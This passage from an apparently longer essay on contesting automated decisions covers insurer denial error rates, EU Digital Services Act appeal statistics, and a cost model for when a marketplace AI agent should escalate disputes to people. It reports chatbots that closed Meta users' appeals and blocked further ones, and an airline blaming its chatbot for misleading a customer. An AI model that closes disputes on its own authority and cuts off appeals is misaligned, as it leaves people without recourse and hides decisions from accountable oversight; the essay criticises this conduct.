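With the 2024 figures, that is 0.093 + 0.885*u*. Insurers would be wrong in 27 per cent of all denials if 20 per cent of the unappealed ones were wrong, and in about 54 per cent if half were. An insurer could estimate *u* by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true value.

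KFF's later brief reports a 67 per cent success rate for 2025, but it uses a different set of data, so the figure doesn't show a fall since 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests that year. Denial rates ranged from 5 per cent at Elevance to 17 per cent at UnitedHealth Group, according to MedCity News (2026). That gap doesn't show which insurer makes more mistakes, because their patients and the treatments that require approval may differ.

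The formula also assumes that a successful appeal means the first decision was wrong. European figures show how unsafe that assumption can be.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people two further places to turn when a platform acts against their content or account. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform itself, which must give them a reasoned decision and tell them where else they can go. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the platform to make these decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This may protect people less than it appears to, because the wording seems to let staff supervise the process without examining every complaint, as an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) points out. A platform might then have one model judge complaints about another model's decisions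 while a manager looks at the monthly totals.

Article 21 lets people take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the law's first two years. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

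Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72 per cent of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

| Decisions by Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 88% |
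| Decisions in which it could review the content | 59% |
| Account suspensions in which it could review the content | 35% |

All three figures are accurate, but a default ruling shows only that the platform didn't defend itself, not that it was wrong. The figure in the last row is the most relevant to someone in the seller's position, but it is also the least reliable. It covers fewer than 150 cases, although the body had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts.

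Winning a dispute may not change anything either if the reviewer lacks the authority to reverse the decision and depends on the goodwill of the party that made it. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of them. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, though it often had to rule without all the relevant information. TikTok handled the content in line with the body's decision almost 90 per cent of the time, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so only about 13 per cent of the time.

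### Appeals that reach only a chatbot

In September 2026, Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells her story from reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but didn't say which rule. Within minutes of appealing, she got a message that her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed would get her human support, but it connected her to another chatbot, which closed her request because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

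The reports don't establish why Meta closed the accounts. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack them, and Meta didn't answer the reporters' questions directly. The bans may have been justified, but neither chatbot could resolve the problem, and by her account she never reached a person who could.

In 2025, Meta restored the Instagram account of an Australian beautician's business and apologised after ABC News asked about it. Meta had disabled the account after she posted a video of herself with her daughter, which it apparently treated as child exploitation, and had rejected her appeal. Very few people can get a journalist to intervene when an appeal fails.

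Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten content removals Meta made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. SmarterArticles reports that Meta now says it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of content. The two figures can't be compared, because Kaplan's is a share of what Meta removed and the newer one is a share of everything people post.

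Dead ends like Ault's are one of several ways organisations avoid answering for an automated decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes and sorted the organisations' responses into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting ways to complain, praising the system, keeping it secret, and making small or late concessions.

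Organisations can deny responsibility for a decision by attributing it either to software or to the people who use it. After its chatbot misled a customer, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". When UnitedHealth was sued over an algorithm used in its coverage decisions, it stressed that the tool only advised the people who decided. A marketplace could use both defences, telling the seller that the agent made the decision and telling a court that its reviewers did. To prevent this, every escalated decision should carry the name or staff number of the person who made it, and the marketplace should accept the decision as its own.

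Secrecy and delay can wear down even people who win. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged cuts to their care made under a Medicaid budgeting formula. When the state claimed the formula was a trade secret, they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. A court-backed settlement in 2017 required the state to replace the formula, but Pi and colleagues found that the replacement still wasn't fully in place fourteen years into the dispute.

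The cases came from news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents, so they can't show how often organisations behave this way. Disputes that end with a quick apology rarely make the news. But they do show why an agent should never be able to close a dispute and block further appeals on its own. An operator that wants to avoid complaints could let the agent block them, and no person would have to refuse them.

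### The cost of sending everything to a person

If chatbots make bad final judges, the marketplace could let a person decide every dispute. If each of the 133 disputed flags takes a reviewer half an hour and costs $25 in wages, the total is about $3,300, which is small compared with the sums at stake. Delay is the bigger problem. One reviewer working 35 hours a week would need almost two weeks to clear the queue, so the average seller would wait about a week. That wait would do about $26,000 of harm to the 55 honest sellers whose suppliers can confirm their invoices, harm the agent could prevent by releasing their money the same day.

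Reviewers probably also become careless with hard cases when they have a long queue of easy ones. The agent should therefore clear the sellers whose evidence it can confirm, within its spending limit, and leave reviewers the 75 or so disputes in which it can't confirm the evidence.

Whether each of those deserves a review depends on the stakes and the remaining doubt. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right, *L* the loss to an innocent person if it stands and *G* the harm of reversing it if she is guilty. Let *s* be the share of wrong findings that a reviewer corrects, *t* the share of right ones that they mistakenly reverse, and *m* the cost of the review, including any harm from waiting. A review is worth having when:

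(1 − *p*)*sL* − *ptG* > *m*

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong findings and reverse 5 per cent of the right ones. The seller has no confirmed invoice, so *p* is 68 per cent. Keeping her headphone income frozen for another week would cost her $100 if she is innocent, and releasing it would do $1,900 of harm if she isn't. The left side is about −$49, because the reviewer's mistakes would do more harm than their corrections prevent. Closing her shop for good might cost her $20,000 if she is innocent, and leaving it open might cost buyers $5,000 if she isn't. The left side is then about $3,030. Even if the agent were 95 per cent sure, the left side would be about $260, so a $25 review would still be worthwhile.

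The calculation depends on figures the marketplace has to measure, and a marketplace can choose figures that spare it the expense of human review. A fixed rule is safer for severe cases. A human should decide whenever the affected person still disputes the finding after the agent has answered her and the action would be permanent or would take away someone's income, home or medical care. Where the law gives her a right to human intervention, as the GDPR often does, she should get it regardless of the calculation.

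The kind of dispute matters too, because some questions aren't the agent's to answer however small the sum.

| Kind of dispute | What the agent may settle alone | What should go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | Keeping a minor, temporary action after rechecking its evidence | Any severe or permanent action |
| Correction of a fact | A reversal, if the source confirms the correction | A refusal, if the loss is severe |
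| New evidence | A reversal, if the source confirms the evidence and it outweighs the rest | Evidence it can't test, if much depends on it |
| Excuse or exception | Exceptions that the rules define | Excuses that the rules don't cover |
| Challenge to the rule | Nothing | Every one, to someone who can change the rule |
| Challenge to the agent's authority | Showing what power the operator gave it | Every one, to someone who can limit that power |

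An agent can send every challenge to a rule upwards without overwhelming the reviewers. If fifty sellers say it's unfair to require them to use authorised wholesalers, the agent can group their objections, attach each seller's own words and ask for one decision that covers them all. It can keep applying the rule in the meantime, subject to the test for pausing. But the objections have to reach someone who sets policy. A seller may accept that she broke the rule and still think it unfair, and a reviewer who can only decide whether she broke it can't resolve that objection.

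The people who wrote the rule will then be judging their own work, so the maxim applies to them as well. An outside body may not solve this. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, checks whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights. If the seller thinks the marketplace's policy itself is unfair to small traders, and the marketplace won't change it, she may need a court, a regulator or a new law.
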